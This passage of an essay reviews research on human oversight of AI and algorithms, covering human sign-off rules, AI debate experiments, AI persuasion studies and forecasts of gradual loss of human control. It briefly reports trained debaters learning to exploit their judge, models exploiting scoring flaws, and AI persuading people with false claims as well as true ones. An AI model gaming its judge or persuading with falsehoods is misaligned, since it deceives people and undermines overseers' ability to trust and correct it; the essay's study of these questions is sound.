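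Reading both documents properly would take about 45 minutes, so someone who joined 20 such services would need 15 hours. Skipping them is sensible for any one person, but it means almost nobody knows what they have agreed to.

Many people don't read consent forms closely, whether for surgery or for a website. But a surgeon still has to explain the operation, and her patients can sue her if she hides a serious risk. Someone joining a website usually has nobody to ask, and has to accept all the terms or go without. People can still refuse, but that gives them little control over what companies do with their data.

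An AI assistant that asked its owner to approve every message, booking and purchase would probably get the same quick clicks. It would do better to ask only about choices that are expensive or hard to undo. The law would then have to protect people in the small decisions, because people mostly won't read about them.

### Human sign-off on algorithms

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to make or review the final decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 such policies. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and 7 required human involvement to be "meaningful".

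Green argues that people can't do the job these policies give them. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. Judges in several American jurisdictions did override their software, but often to detain people it had recommended releasing. Explanations of a system's recommendations don't reliably help, and some have made people trust wrong recommendations more. Green also sees a basic mismatch in asking people to check a system their employer bought because it predicts better than they do.

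Green argues that sign-off also does harm, because it makes a bad system look safe and moves the blame to whoever signed. Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although by his own account the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green thinks the chief, who had chosen to use the system, and the companies that supplied it were more responsible than the investigators.

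His criticism of *Loomis* is similar. The court upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But if a score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

A newer experiment supports part of this. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted errors in the figures.

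| Type of error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt figure, such as swapped digits | 82% |
| Right table, wrong year or category | 77% |
| Figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

The reviewers were good at spotting slips but poor at spotting mistakes that required them to understand the rules. When they had to correct each figure they flagged, they flagged fewer errors but also fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the best reviewers made no clear difference. People who liked AI missed more errors than people who were sceptical of it, which is a problem for an agency where the staff keenest on AI volunteer to work with the software.

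Grimon and Mills found a much better result in child protection. In their trial of 4,681 cases, teams of social workers could consult a risk score for some families, chosen at random. The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The teams were free to ignore it. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children whose teams could see the score, although the teams didn't investigate more families overall.

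The social workers didn't simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the tool, which summarised a family's history, left them more time to think about what had changed at home. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have alone. They had to estimate this because it was neither legal nor practical to let the algorithm decide by itself.

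People had different jobs in the two experiments. Beck's reviewers had to find mistakes in a system's work, and most of them knew little about emissions accounting. The social workers combined the algorithm's score with information it lacked, such as the details of the latest report. A patient is in the social workers' position when he tells his urologist how much his sex life matters to him, but he would be in the reviewers' position if she asked him to check her reading of his biopsy. This suggests that human sign-off is most useful when the person signing has information the system lacks.

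Evidence from courts is mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a trial of software whose recommendations judges followed 70 percent of the time, and other studies in which officials often overrode algorithms' recommendations. In one study, some judges outperformed the algorithm. Green's conclusion that people can't oversee algorithms is therefore too sweeping, but he is right that nobody should assume they can.

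He would require agencies, before using an algorithm, to publish evidence that it suits the decision and that staff make better decisions with it. The public would then review and approve the agency's case. This comes closer to consent by the people affected than one official's signature does. It also resembles how regulators test a medicine before doctors can offer it, so that patients don't have to judge its safety themselves.

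### Two models arguing before a judge

Someone who can't check an AI system's advice could ask a second system to argue against it. In AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models defend opposite answers to a question and a less expert judge picks one. The hope is that the judge can tell which side has the better argument more easily than they could work out the answer alone.

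Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people and ten scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well, such as "mirror life". Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken view.

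| How people got their advice | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One model arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Two models debating, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Two models debating, several judges with weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped people but a single adviser didn't, perhaps because a lone adviser argued just as hard for the false statement as for the true one. The gain from debate is real but modest. Guessing between the two statements would be right half the time, and more than four in ten judges were still wrong after the debate. The 507 people were spread over five experiments, so each figure rests on roughly a hundred of them.

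AI judges did less well. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. These results are a problem for a company that wants a cheaper model to judge the debates in place of its directors.

Earlier results were mixed too. In the research that Carro and colleagues review, debate worked best when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers have also begun to train models through debate. Kenton and colleagues reported in 2026 that this made models less likely to exploit flaws in how they were scored, but in work by Wells and colleagues, the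 debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

Debate avoids one weakness of a second opinion, which is that two doctors may agree only because they share a mistake. Debaters have to disagree. But two copies of one model have the same gaps in their knowledge, so if neither knows about a treatment, the judge won't hear of it, much like a patient whose urologist never mentions monitoring. Also, one statement was always true in these experiments. A family deciding whether to move for a better-paid job could use a debate to check claims about house prices, but not to find out how much they would miss their friends.

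### Persuasion and voluntariness

Valid consent also has to be voluntary. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to worry about this. Its four experiments, with 6,923 people, compared AI models with human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

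The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's views 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI models moved people's views 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them didn't make the debaters significantly more persuasive. In a separate test, AI persuaded people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did.

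The models seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they wrote more. They wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

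Giving someone a lot of facts isn't coercion, and true facts may leave them better informed. But people in these experiments couldn't tell when the facts were false, so a person's feeling that she decided freely is poor evidence that nobody manipulated her. She is in much the same position as a patient who has heard a slanted description of monitoring. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy these systems than on their audiences. Telling people they are talking to an AI may not help much, since researchers haven't found that labeling messages as AI-written makes them less persuasive.

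When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is an argument for cooling-off periods before a large purchase or a change of pension, but it is unclear how long they should be because nobody measured the effect after a day or a week. Waiting also can't help someone who has already acted, and the charity kept the money people had given on the day.

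These were conversations between strangers about public policy, and the largest stake was £1. People may be harder to persuade about their own savings, or when a friend or an adviser they trust disagrees with the chatbot. But someone who consults the same chatbot every day may come to trust it as they would a friend.

### When refusing is costly

There is a good case that people can stay in charge of decisions even when they don't understand the advice, as patients do because they can refuse treatment, seek second opinions and rely on their doctors' duties to them. Lawmakers could create similar safeguards for AI advice by making the companies behind it liable for false claims, requiring them to disclose who pays for a recommendation, and having independent testers look for slanted advice. A family choosing a mortgage would then be in much the same position as a patient choosing a treatment,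 with one large decision, some time to make it, and an adviser who could be penalized for misleading them.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such arrangements would last. They expect AI systems to make business decisions faster and better than people, on a scale too large and complex for anyone to oversee, so firms that insist on strict human oversight would lose out to firms that don't. The board of a careful firm could still reject its system's advice, but every rejection would cost it money, and as its human experts left, it would become less able to tell which advice to reject. Kulveit and colleagues think something similar could happen to individuals. Living without AI might become like going to court without a lawyer, which people are free to do but usually find too risky. The board and the individual would then have only formal authority over their decisions.

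There is little direct evidence for this forecast yet. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Firms also have reasons to keep people involved, since a system that makes an expensive mistake can't be sued or dismissed.

Still, the argument points to competition, which the medical model leaves out. A patient who chooses monitoring loses nothing when another patient chooses surgery, so the law can protect his refusal just by making the surgeon respect it. A company that refuses its AI system's advice may lose customers to one that accepts, and no duty on the adviser can prevent that. A rule that bound every competitor could prevent it, for example by requiring human approval before any firm closed a factory or cut off a customer's electricity. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that firms which profit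 from AI will lobby against such rules, and that countries compete too. That makes the rules harder to pass, but governments already impose safety rules on industries that dislike them.

A board can also check whether it still has real authority. If it has never rejected the system's advice, the advice may be good, or the directors may no longer be able to judge it. To find out, the board could have its own staff make some of the decisions without the system and compare the results, but only while it still employs people who can make those decisions.
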